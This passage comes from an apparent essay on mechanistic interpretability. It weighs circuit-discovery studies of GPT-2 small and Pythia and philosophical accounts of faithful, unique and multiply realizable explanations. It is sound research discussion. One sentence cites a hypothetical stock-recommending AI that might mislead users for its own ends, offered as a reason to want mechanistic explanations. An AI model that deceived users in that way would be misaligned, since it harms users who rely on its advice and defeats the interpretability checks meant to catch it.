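They take the results for single connections as evidence that none of the three is indispensable. The results for pairs are odd, however, because any one cut already breaks the chain and a second can't damage it further. Yet cutting a pair lowers accuracy from almost 100% to about 31%. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model usually ranks the wrong name above the right one.

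The second cut must matter because other paths use the same connections. The connection from the input to the first MLP block, for example, indirectly affects nearly everything that follows. But this doesn't easily explain every pair. After the connection from head 10.7 to the output is removed, the head can influence the answer only through its own layer's MLP block and the final layer, so it would be surprising if removing part of the head's input then made the model fail. Chen and colleagues don't explain the pattern, and someone should reproduce it before anyone draws conclusions from it.

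The results also don't show that the model can do the whole task without the chain. When the researchers barred all three connections from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. They succeeded only after splitting the prompts into two groups. In one group, the right answer is always the first name mentioned, as in the example with Mary and John, and in the other it is always the second. Either group alone is an easier task than IOI, because a circuit can succeed by always choosing the name in the same position, without detecting which name is repeated.

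### A head that works against the right answer

Head 10.7 is strange to find in a minimal circuit for this task because Wang and colleagues classed it as one of the two negative name movers, which lower the correct name's score. It is also the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied.

The head's wiring may explain how a chain through it can produce the right answer, although Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. The query and key inputs determine where a head attends, and the value input determines what it copies. The chain supplies only the value. Because the query and key are set to zero, every position gets the same attention score, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the prompt and suppresses each word according to how often it occurs.

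"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, including the comma. Suppose full attention to a name would lower its logit by c. If attention is spread evenly over the tokens, the logit for "John" falls by 2c/14 because the name occurs twice, and the logit for "Mary" falls by c/14, which leaves a difference of c/14 in favour of "Mary". The right answer in an IOI prompt is always the name that occurs once, so even attention favours it without any of the usual steps.

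If this explanation is right, zero ablation has reversed the head's role. In the intact model, the head attends mainly to "Mary" and suppresses it, although it is the right answer. In the isolated chain, the head mainly suppresses "John". Adding another mention of Mary would be a simple way to test this, because both names would then occur twice and the trick would favour neither.

The chain's 86.7% accuracy therefore shows that these weights can solve most IOI prompts, but not that the model solves them this way. The same limit applies to any circuit that researchers test alone, because its components may then do something they never do in the full model. To find out what the components normally do, researchers have to examine the intact model as it runs, including where each head attends and whether its direct effect helps or hurts the right answer.

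### Different circuits with the same function

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. Their main task was to copy a repeated sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C, for example, the model should predict D. They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed the bands in natural proportions. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with three sets of prompts for each condition.

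The circuits differed considerably, especially in the larger models. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their connections on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The gap was small but statistically reliable. By itself, it could mean that the model has partly separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens.

To test that idea, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. The added connections improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in their own. If they were specialised for, say, rare tokens, they should have helped much more with rare tokens than with common ones. In all but the smallest model, connections that appeared in at least three conditions closed 99% of the accuracy gap between the fully shared connections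 and a complete circuit. The researchers call this "phantom specialization", a difference in structure without a matching difference in function.

They also checked that their methods could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt: copy a token from the prompt, or give an answer memorised in training. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recalling memorised answers depended on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, and circuits for different rules shared 21%. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

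This is good evidence that different circuits can reflect one mechanism, although the circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the rarer bands were right on 92.1% of prompts with common tokens, but circuits from the more common bands were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the circuits for rarer tokens being larger. They chose copying because it requires the same computation whatever the tokens are, which made it a likely place to find a single mechanism. A smaller set of tests on subject–verb agreement gave broadly similar results.

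### Different settings, different conclusions

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the analysis and reached a much less reassuring conclusion. It studied GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using 15,840 combinations of published options for the search objective, ablation type, corrupted prompts, evaluation metric, size threshold, prompt wording and random seed. The rule for choosing a circuit's size rejected every candidate in more than half of these combinations, leaving 7,561.

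A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The statement gave the part of the model that was mainly responsible (early, middle or late layers) and whether few or many components were involved. Two combinations of settings chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that many components were involved, mainly in early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that a few components were involved, mainly in late layers. Fixing the evaluation metric, the setting that mattered most, reduced disagreement only to 59.4%.

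Mahale also tested whether these circuits did the same thing despite their differences. Two circuits agreed on a prompt if both were right or both were wrong, and this happened 60.3% of the time. Some agreement is bound to happen by chance, so the study used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here chance agreement was about 59.7%, and kappa was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits were functionally unrelated and that the account in which many circuits share one mechanism does not apply to them.

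### How far the methods explain the conflict

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a sequence | IOI |
| What varied | Token frequency and the sample of prompts | Seven analysis settings |
| Circuit size | About 3% to 31% of connections, depending on the model | 10 to 10,000 connections (0.03% to 31%) |
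| Circuit accuracy | At least 80% of the model's own, except in the smallest model | 51% to 95%, rising with size |
| Agreement on individual prompts | 78% to 93%, except in the smallest model | 60% |

Many of Mahale's circuits couldn't do the task. About a third had only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right about half the time, no better than guessing. They could still be included in the study because about half of the circuits were found using comprehensiveness, a metric of how much worse the model performs without the circuit. A circuit can score well on that metric without being able to do the task alone. So these circuits are not competing explanations that all passed the same tests.

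Circuit size also affected the statements, because they mentioned the number of components. When Mahale left out this number and compared only circuits of equal size, the rate of disagreement fell from 73.2% to 27.1%. The rate for random circuits of the same sizes was 38.2%.

In both studies, the figures for agreement on individual prompts are less informative than they look. If two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of prompts. The circuits in the four larger Pythia models had average accuracies between 88% and 96%, so with unrelated mistakes they would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts, which is almost exactly what Bayat Makou and colleagues observed. Their case for a shared function therefore has to rest on the transfer tests, which are much stronger evidence.

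Mahale's kappa has a different weakness. The random seed determined which prompts each circuit was tested on, and the paper does not state whether the two circuits in a pair were tested on the same ones. If they often were not, kappa would be close to zero however similar the circuits were. Kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every circuit size, even for circuits with 10,000 connections and 95% accuracy. Mismatched prompts could explain these low values, but so could circuits that make unrelated mistakes.

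These differences probably explain most of the conflict over function. The two studies largely agree about structure, since both found that a search can return very different circuits for the same behaviour. The 27.1% figure also still holds, so reasonable analysts could disagree about which layers matter even when their circuits are the same size.

Smaller changes than Mahale's can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues varied only the order in which ACDC examined the heads within each layer, which does not affect what the model does. The resulting circuits had 353 connections on average but only 174 in common. To settle the question of function, researchers would need to take circuits of equal size and accuracy from different settings and score them all on the same prompts.

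### What stricter tests narrow down

Some of the variety comes from tests that are easy to pass. An IOI circuit usually counts as successful if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, even if its probabilities for every other word are wrong. Chen and colleagues compared this target with a stricter one, which requires the circuit to match the full model's probabilities for all possible next words. They used the EdgePruning method on IOI and on a task of completing the documentation for a computer function.

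| Task | Target for the circuit | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Prefer the right name | 6.4% | 98.7% |
| IOI | Match all the model's probabilities | 34.0% | 97.0% |
| Documentation | Prefer the right word | 10.9% | 99.8% |
| Documentation | Match all the model's probabilities | 34.4% | 88.3% |

Chen and colleagues regard the higher overlap as only apparent stability, because a circuit that has to match every probability may keep connections unrelated to the task. That may be true of some of those connections. But two circuits that differ in most of their predictions aren't equally good descriptions of the same model, so a researcher who wants to know what the model does, and not only what would be enough to choose between two names, has good reason to prefer the stricter target of matching every probability.

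The choice of ablation also affects how much the circuits overlap. In the experiment on the order of heads, when removed connections carried activations from another prompt, the ACDC circuits shared 29% of all the connections that appeared in any of them. When removed connections carried zeros, the circuits shared only 4%. The circuits found with zeros were also about six times as large, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, though the drop fits the evidence from head 10.7 that zeros can make unusual solutions work.

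Repeating the search helps separate stable connections from accidental ones. In the copying task, 57% to 82% of the connections that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in every frequency condition also appeared in all three repeated extractions, compared with 1% of those found in only one condition. The researchers recommend running at least three extractions and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. This gives a more reliable circuit, but it can discard real alternative routes if each run finds a different one.

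No test in these studies narrows the candidate circuits to one. Méloux and colleagues found that even in their tiny networks, preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. They also question whether a circuit should be rejected only because it is slightly larger than another. Whether it matters in principle that more than one candidate remains depends on what an explanation is for.

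It is also unclear how much of the variety comes from the model itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible sources. The search may be unstable and return different connections each time. Several small circuits may be equally good descriptions of one mechanism. Or the model may contain several independent pathways that can each perform the task, which biologists call degeneracy. Their results directly support the first two and are compatible with the third.

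A model with two independent pathways could still do the task after losing either one, but not after losing both, as with the Redundant network. For almost all of the 75 copying circuits, removing that circuit alone reduced accuracy to zero, and removing either of the two IOI circuits reduced GPT-2 small to chance performance. These circuits are therefore not backups for each other, however well each performs alone. The search for the IOI circuits favoured this result, though, because Chen and colleagues penalised any circuit whose removal left the rest of the model able to do the task. A search for independent pathways would have to look for circuits where removing any one leaves the model able to do the task but removing them all does not.

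## Does a faithful explanation have to be the only one?

It's a problem for several explanations of one behaviour to pass the same tests only if at most one of them can be faithful. Méloux and colleagues think mechanistic interpretability takes this for granted. They link the assumption to psychology, since people prefer a single coherent account and conflicting accounts leave them feeling that a question is unresolved. That may explain why the assumption is common, but it doesn't show that the assumption is true. An argument for it needs three premises:

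1. A faithful explanation describes the actual mechanism behind a behaviour.
2. Each behaviour has one actual mechanism.
3. Two different explanations cannot both describe that mechanism.

It follows that a behaviour has at most one faithful explanation. "Faithful" here has to mean mechanistically faithful, which requires the explanation to describe the network's internals correctly. If matching the outputs were enough, the Redundant network would be a counterexample.

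### Describing the actual mechanism

Ontic accounts of explanation, which start from what exists in the world and not from how people describe it, support the premise that a faithful explanation describes the actual mechanism. In *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, Craver (2014) gives the example of the action potential, the electrical pulse in a nerve cell. A teacher can explain the pulse to a class by describing it, but the flow of ions across the cell's membrane also explains the pulse, in the sense that it produces it. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Craver follows, wrote in 1989 that explanations of this second kind "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them".

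On this view, a description explains something only if it fits what actually produced the thing. Craver distinguishes how something could have come about from how it actually did. Bacteria cause gastric ulcers, but emotional stress could have caused them, as people once thought. A theory based on stress could be detailed and convincing, and even make some correct predictions, without explaining ulcers.

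A circuit that researchers have tested only by running it alone likewise explains how the network could produce the behaviour. The three-connection chain through head 10.7 is one way GPT-2 small's weights can select the right name, but in the intact model that head lowers the right name's score. So the premise is right that a faithful explanation has to describe the actual mechanism.

It is less clear how much of the mechanism the explanation has to cover. Craver thinks a description should ideally include all the relevant factors and nothing else. Two descriptions that met this ideal could differ only in wording, as the uniqueness argument requires. But Craver also recognises sketches, which can be true but leave gaps. For example, someone can describe memory as encoding, storage and retrieval without knowing how the brain does them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's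 *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he accepts that scientists often have good practical reasons to leave out details. Povich (2017), in *Model and World*, defends an ontic account on which a model explains a phenomenon if and only if it gives approximately true information about what the phenomenon depends on, which it can do without being complete.

Naming a single pathway as the explanation of Redundant's output doesn't meet Craver's ideal. When x is 1, A1 and A2 both send a full signal, so an account of all the relevant factors has to include both.

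### One mechanism for each behaviour

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanations have one correct target to match. They call it the ur-explanation, an idealised account of how a network behaves on some range of inputs, in terms of the structures it has learned. They define faithfulness as how closely an explanation matches the network's activations layer by layer, so explanations can be more or less faithful, but they take the target to be fixed.

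This definition can distinguish the three tiny networks even though their outputs are the same, because an explanation that gives the values of both A1 and A2 can match only one of the networks.

Matching activations on ordinary inputs isn't enough, though. Suppose someone explains Backup by claiming that A2 is always 0, whatever happens to A1. This matches every activation for both values of x, but it wrongly implies that the output would be 0 if A1 were removed. To exclude this explanation, the definition has to cover interventions too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi come close to this elsewhere in their paper when they require an explanation to match the model's causal structure at each stage.

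Their case for the ur-explanation adapts the no-miracles argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam used to defend the view that successful scientific theories are approximately true. If the theories were far from the truth, their success in predicting new results would be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice:

- **To the network:** It performs well on data it has never seen, which would be miraculous if its internal representations didn't correspond at least roughly to real structure in the world. So the network contains something for an explanation to describe.
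- **To the researcher's explanation:** If it predicts the activations at each layer and holds up under interventions, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were far from the ur-explanation. So its success is evidence that it is faithful.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that ur-explanations are well defined and unique. Their argument gives some support to the first claim but hardly any to the second. A network with two parallel pathways can perform as well on new data as a network with one, so good performance is no reason to expect a single pathway. The argument about the researcher's explanation is also weaker when a rival explanation does equally well. If two explanations contradict each other and both predict everything anyone has tested, at least one of them succeeds for some reason other than being true. Méloux and colleagues found many such rivals in their XOR network, although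 their tests didn't require an explanation to account for every neuron. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be far too weak to establish this kind of faithfulness.

Whether each behaviour has one mechanism also depends on what counts as a mechanism. If a mechanism is everything that happens in the network during a run, there is only one by definition. If it is a route from input to output, Redundant has two, and both are active.

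What belongs in an explanation also depends on how people describe the behaviour. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, explains that philosophers identify a mechanism by the phenomenon it produces. So A2 belongs in an explanation of how Backup withstands the loss of A1, but not in one of how it normally produces y.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject what they call "the One True Decomposition", the idea that a network has a single natural division into parts. They point out that biological mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and that researchers choose which to study according to their goals. They regard ways of dividing up a network as tools for explaining it, with different ones suited to different purposes.

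This is a good reason to doubt that there is one right set of parts. Researchers can choose whether to study heads, neurons or directions, but they can't choose what is true of them. Their goals don't affect whether head 10.7 raises or lowers the right name's score on a given prompt.

### The complete causal record

The full list of a network's weights, together with every activation during a run, seems to satisfy all three premises. It leaves nothing out, and there is only one such list for a given network and input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this kind of trace the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. But they don't think it is usually a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

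Besides being too long, the record doesn't separate what mattered from what didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* makes a similar point about a gas that expands into a larger container. Nobody could trace the collisions of its 6 × 10²³ molecules, and even a complete trace would leave out the fact that the molecules could have taken a great many other paths and still produced the same final pressure. That fact is part of why the pressure came out as it did. Similarly, many of GPT-2 small's activations on the Mary and John prompt could have been different without changing the model's answer, but a record of them doesn't mark which ones.

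The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory, which requires an explanation to show how the outcome would have changed if its causes had been different. This excludes irrelevant claims even when they are true. For example, a man who takes birth control pills doesn't become pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either.

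Critics have objected that Woodward's requirement favours the most detailed description available, because more detail lets people answer more questions about what would have happened. The objection has some force here, since someone who has all the weights can answer any such question by changing an activation and rerunning the rest of the model. But each answer comes from a separate experiment, and the person still has to find the pattern in the results. The complete description is better thought of as material for working out an explanation.

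Selecting what matters doesn't always give a unique result. Another philosopher, Michael Strevens, starts with a full causal account and removes every detail that the outcome didn't require. If the outcome is that a window broke, for instance, the account can leave out whatever affected only the way it broke. When x is 1 in Redundant, this procedure can remove the activity of either A1 or A2, because the other is enough for the output, but it can't remove both. It can therefore end with either of two explanations. A circuit search that removes connections one at a time has the same problem, since the order of removal determines which redundant input remains.

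One could instead replace both with the weaker statement that at least one of the two components was active. Strevens allows this only if the alternatives are physically similar, so he would not accept "a rock or a sonic boom" as the explanation of a broken window. It's hard to say how his standard would apply to two attention heads.

The uniqueness argument therefore works for the complete record, where nobody has to choose what to include, but not for explanations that people can use. Those have to leave things out, and two researchers can leave out different things without either making a mistake.

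### When two explanations can both be true

Some explanations differ because they answer different questions. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that when we ask why something happened, we are asking why it happened rather than some alternative. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean "Why is it warped now, when it was straight before?" or "Why is this one warped, when that one is straight?" These questions could have different answers that are both correct.

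When researchers who study IOI pick the logit difference as their measure, they choose to ask why the model prefers "Mary" to "John". A component that raises the scores of both names equally contributes nothing to that measure, but it may help explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "the". A circuit for one comparison can therefore leave out parts that belong in a circuit for the other.

However, this removes only an apparent conflict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, traditional theories of explanation can accept contrasts, because a contrast only specifies more exactly what people want explained. Someone who believes in a unique explanation can say there is one for each contrast.

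Explanatory pluralism holds that the world is too complex for any single explanation, and that several can coexist because they serve different aims or simplify in different ways. But Méloux and colleagues held both the aim and the type of simplification fixed, so this kind of pluralism doesn't account for the competing explanations they found.

Even so, some of the explanations they would call incompatible can both be true. "A1 copies the input to the output" and "A2 copies the input to the output" count as incompatible explanations of Redundant because they put the same algorithm in different places. Yet both are correct, and they would contradict each other only if each also meant that no other component copies the input to the output.

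Pluralism doesn't, however, make it acceptable to assert two conflicting claims when the tests can't decide between them. Suppose a researcher has only the ablation results that Redundant and Backup share. Those results are consistent with A2 being either active or inactive before the ablation, but only one of these is true.

A researcher can tell these situations apart by asking whether both claims could be true of the same network.

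| Two claims about the same network | Could both be true? | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A1 is enough to make y = 1 when x = 1. A2 is enough to make y = 1 when x = 1. | Yes | Each component with the other ablated |
| A2 is active in the intact network when x = 1. A2 is inactive in the intact network when x = 1. | No | A2's activation |
| Some heads promote "Italy" because they read the subject. Other heads promote "Italy" because they read the relation. | Yes | What each group attends to, and its direct effect |
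| A neuron would respond to Q without P. The same neuron would not respond to Q without P. | No | The neuron's response when someone switches on Q alone |

The two IOI circuits with few shared connections can each do the task alone, and these findings are compatible. But the claim that the intact model contains two independent routes conflicts with the results of removing either circuit.

### Two versions of classical mechanics

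If the evidence isn't enough to choose between rival theories, philosophers say that it underdetermines them. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which they say posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

Consider a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, where q is how far the spring is stretched. The Lagrangian version describes the state by position q and velocity v and uses the function

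L = ½mv² − ½kq²

The Hamiltonian version describes the state by position q and momentum p and uses

H = p²/2m + ½kq²

The rule for L is that ∂L/∂v changes at the rate ∂L/∂q. Since ∂L/∂v is mv and ∂L/∂q is −kq, the mass times its acceleration equals −kq. The rules for H are that q changes at the rate ∂H/∂p = p/m and p changes at the rate −∂H/∂q = −kq. The first rule means that p = mv, so the second again gives mass times acceleration equal to −kq, and no measurement of the spring could favour one version over the other.

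It is disputed whether the two versions of classical mechanics are rival theories. Barrett, in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, reports that physicists and mathematicians normally treat them as the same theory in different language, but rarely define what makes two theories the same. One possible standard requires the theories' mathematical models to have the same structure. Barrett considers this too strict, because two versions of general relativity that differ only in a choice of plus and minus signs would count as different theories. He prefers to count two theories as equivalent if the models of each can be translated into models of the other and back without losing anything. The two versions of mechanics can be equivalent by this standard, but that depends on how one understands each of them.

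Others think one version describes the world better. Hunt, Carcassi and Aidala report that Jill North favours the Hamiltonian version because it needs less mathematical structure, while Erik Curiel favours the Lagrangian version because it isolates constraints that every classical system must satisfy. They add that the proof of equivalence covers only a subclass of systems. French's *Metaphysical underdetermination* (2011) defends an approach that emphasises the structure that different formulations share.

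So the example is less clear than Méloux and colleagues suggest, but still useful for thinking about circuits. Before treating two explanations as rivals, researchers should check whether they differ in more than notation. Méloux and colleagues did some of this by treating explanations as the same if they differed only by swapping the labels 0 and 1. The threshold between "off" and "on" for a neuron may also be partly a matter of convention. If two researchers agree on all of a neuron's activations and on what would happen under every intervention, but put the threshold in different places, there may be no further fact about which threshold is right.

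Experiments can in principle settle many disagreements about networks, because researchers can read every activation exactly and change any of them, which physicists can't do with most of the systems they study. For example, an experiment could decide between two explanations that disagree about whether A2 is active, or about what would happen if someone cut a connection. In such cases, the evidence may underdetermine the explanation only because nobody has run the experiment yet.

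In practice, some questions may stay open because a large network has too many combinations of components to test. Méloux and colleagues mention such computational limits as a reason interpretability researchers may never settle on unique explanations. These limits would restrict what researchers can find out, but they wouldn't make contradictory explanations true.

### Is it enough to predict and control a network?

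A pragmatist might reply that it doesn't matter which explanation is true as long as the one people use helps them predict and control a network's behavior. Two incompatible explanations could then both be acceptable. Méloux and colleagues present this as one reasonable response to their results and apply it to the dispute over whether patching a direction can switch on a dormant pathway. They think the dispute is resolved once each side states what its explanation is for, because the direction is useful for prediction and manipulation whichever pathway the patch uses.

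That settles whether the direction is useful, but whether the intact model uses it to carry the position of a name is a separate factual question. An explanation of Makelov and colleagues' toy network that included the dormant unit in the normal computation would be false, however well the patch worked.

Williams and colleagues write that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure. This may seem to be the pragmatist's view, but it is stricter, because causal understanding requires more than prediction and control. They also want researchers to show that the parts they identify play well-defined causal roles in producing the behaviour. Their pluralism about which parts to study therefore doesn't justify false claims about what those parts do.

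Prediction alone is a weak standard. Craver imagines a neuron that drives two others, which don't affect each other. The activity of either one predicts the other's but doesn't explain it, and stimulating one wouldn't control the other.

A bigger problem for the pragmatic reply is that people often want explanations to cover situations they haven't tested. Craver admits that someone who already knows everything a system does can build a model that fits it, whatever the real mechanism is, but people rarely know that much. They are more likely to predict what will happen in new conditions, or when a part breaks, if they know something about the mechanism.

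Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar objection to explanations based only on behaviour. A network has too many possible inputs for anyone to describe its response to each one, so such an explanation has to leave out many inputs or lump them together. Either way, it may fail on unusual inputs. Their example is an AI system that recommends a stock. Its past success is some reason to follow the advice, but a user would also want to know what makes the company a good investment, especially if the system might be misleading people for its own ends.

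The pragmatist can respond by asking for more predictions, including ones about interventions. Woodward's concept of invariance is useful here. It is the range of changes over which a generalisation continues to hold. For example, the force from a spring is proportional to how far it is stretched, but this rule no longer applies once the spring is stretched so far that it breaks.

For networks, too, whether an explanation is good enough for prediction and control depends on the range of changes someone makes to them. Someone who only ablates whole components has no practical reason to distinguish Redundant from Backup, but someone who cuts single connections does.

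Requiring an explanation to predict the effect of every possible intervention on the network's parts is about as demanding as requiring it to be true of the network's causal structure. An explanation that works only for a narrower range of interventions may be adequate within that range, but this isn't enough to call it mechanistically faithful.

Van Fraassen held a more radical kind of pragmatism, in which what counts as a relevant answer depends on the context of the question. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that his theory puts no limits on relevance, so someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and use it to explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets.

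Van Fraassen's defenders can reply that current science rules out such a relation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this gives little guidance when scientists accept a model and disagree about whether it explains something. Interpretability researchers often disagree in this way. They may agree on what happened when they ran a circuit alone but not on whether it explains the intact model. People's interests can determine which question to ask about a network without determining which answers are true.

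### What a faithful but non-unique explanation commits one to

The uniqueness argument fails because a faithful explanation can describe part of what happens in a network, and several partial descriptions can be true at once. But two faithful explanations can't contradict each other. Calling an explanation faithful but not unique therefore commits a researcher to the following:

- **Every claim is true.** This includes claims about the roles of components and the interventions they would withstand. If a claim is about a circuit running alone, the explanation has to say so and not present it as a description of the intact model.
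- **Omissions are explicit.** The reader should be able to tell which parts of the network the researchers left out, which they kept running in the background, and how small an effect had to be for them to ignore it.
- **There is no claim of indispensability.** To say that a pathway is enough to produce the behaviour does not imply that the behaviour needs it, or that no other pathway contributes. Those claims need their own evidence.

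The tiny networks show where a partial explanation goes too far.

| Network | Faithful partial explanation when x = 1 | Claim that would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | A1 is active, and its signal is enough to make y = 1. | Without A1, y would be 0. |
| Backup | A1 produces y in the intact network. | Without A1, y would be 0. |
| Shared | A1 supplies half of y. | A1 supplies all of y. |

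"A1 computes y" can thus be faithful to Redundant if it means only that A1 supplies a sufficient signal, with A2's role left open. It can be faithful to Backup as a description of normal runs. It isn't faithful to Shared on either reading, because A1 supplies only half of the output.

Woodward's theory shows why the wording matters. The equation y = A1 holds on every normal run of both Redundant and Backup. But if someone sets A1 to 0 while x is 1, the equation predicts an output of 0, while both networks still output 1. An explanation is therefore false if it uses y = A1 to predict what would happen without A1. For Redundant, y = min(1, A1 + A2) gives the right output whichever components someone ablates.

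One objection is that this standard makes faithfulness too easy, because a statement can meet it and explain almost nothing. A researcher could say only that "A1 is active when x is 1," which is true of both Redundant and Backup, and state what this omits. That statement doesn't connect A1 to the output. An explanation also has to be informative, which means it has to answer the question someone asked. A true account of one pathway may answer "How can this network produce y?" but it can't answer "Would y stop if we removed this pathway?"

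Omissions that nobody knows about are harder to deal with. A researcher who ablates one component at a time and never finds A2 can't list it among the parts left out. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter criteria could help, such as requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to give a causal reason for excluding any component. This may be impossible to check fully in a large model. Researchers can at least report which interventions they tried and what kinds of pathway those interventions could have missed. For example, ablating only single components can miss a component whose work another can take over.

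## Multiple realizability and the level at which to explain

An explanation of Redundant doesn't have to name a pathway. Whenever the output is 1, at least one of the two components is active, and for many purposes it doesn't matter which. Researchers could treat real networks the same way by grouping interchangeable parts into one coarser variable. But a description coarse enough to cover every pathway may also fit networks that work quite differently. Since the 1960s, philosophers have argued about when to prefer coarser explanations, mainly with minds and brains as their examples.

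### One function, different structures

A state or function is multiply realizable if relevantly different physical structures, called its realizers, can carry it out. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science introduces the idea with the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on brain structures called mushroom bodies in bees.

In 1967, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used this idea against the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state, as water is identical to H₂O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reduces his argument to two premises, that at least some kinds of mental state can have several distinct physical realizers, and that a kind that can have several realizers isn't identical to any one of them. So some mental kinds aren't identical to any single physical kind. Jerry Fodor extended the argument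 to economics and other sciences in 1974. People can pay with coins or with a signed cheque, so a law about payments need not match a law about any one kind of physical event.

A defender of the identity theory could reply that a mental state is identical to the whole list of its realizers, so that pain is this brain state or that one or a third. Jaegwon Kim objected that such a list isn't a proper scientific kind, because its members may have too little in common for scientists to generalise from one to another. His example was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Tests on jadeite reveal little about nephrite. If the realizers of pain differ as much, pain may not be a proper kind either.

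Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that multiple realization is as common as many philosophers assume. They want evidence that the realizers differ in ways that matter to the function. In one experiment, researchers rerouted ferrets' optic nerves to the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see to some extent. Shapiro pointed out that they saw much worse than normal ferrets, so the function was not quite the same. Their auditory cortex had also developed some of the anatomy of a visual cortex, so the structures were less different than they first seemed.

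This demand is useful for networks too. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the computation. A1 and A2 in Redundant are also duplicates, since both copy the input. The three tiny networks are a better example of multiple realization, because they all compute y = x but respond differently to damage.

### Several realizers inside one network

Putnam compared separate systems, such as mammals and molluscs. Redundant pathways are realizers inside a single system, where they can interact. Two pathways may both be active on the same input, or one may keep the other inactive. A list of the realizers isn't a full account of the network because it leaves out how they affect one another.

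Kim's objection is weaker in this setting. Pathways in one network often feed the same later components, so they share at least their effect on those components. In Redundant, the output depends only on the coarser variable, A1 + A2, which anyone can calculate from the activations.

Multiple realizability also doesn't make it pointless to study the parts. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024; not the McGrath who studied the Hydra effect) accept that psychological kinds aren't identical to physical ones, but deny that researchers can therefore study the mind without looking at brains or artificial networks. A chess player doesn't need to know what the pawns are made of, but someone working out the rules by watching games would learn a lot from noticing that the pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape. Interpretability researchers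 are in the observer's position, because nobody has given them the network's rules.

### When the coarser cause is the better one

In 1992, Stephen Yablo used the example of a pigeon called Sophie who has learned to peck at red targets and nothing else. When she pecks at a scarlet target, Yablo preferred to say that she pecks because it is red, not because it is scarlet, since she would also have pecked at other shades of red. In his terms, the red colour is more proportional to the effect. "Coloured" would be too broad, because Sophie wouldn't peck at a blue target.

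Yablo also held that the scarlet colour did not cause the peck. Shapiro and Elliott Sober thought this went too far. Suppose a rule gives Y = 6 both when X = 3 and when X = 22. On an occasion when X is 3, it still seems right to say that X = 3 caused Y = 6, even though 22 would have given the same result. Woodward agrees with them in *Proportionality* (2021) and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. On his account, a causal claim can be false, like the prediction that Sophie will peck at any coloured target. It can also be true but omit something, as "scarlet" omits the other shades she would peck at. Applied to Redundant, "A1's activity caused the output" is true but omits A2.

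A related test from Woodward (2018), in *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, is easier to apply to a network. Suppose many low-level variables affect an outcome. A few high-level variables can replace them if, once someone has fixed the high-level values by intervention, further changes to the low-level variables make no difference to the outcome as long as they keep those values the same. For the tiny networks, a natural candidate is

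Z = min(1, A1 + A2)

If each component in Redundant is either 0 or 1, Z equals 1 for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the output is 1 in all three cases. Z equals 0 only for (0, 0), where the output is 0. So once Z is fixed, the output doesn't depend on which component is active. The variable "A1 is active" fails the test, because when A1 is fixed at 0, changing A2 still changes the output.

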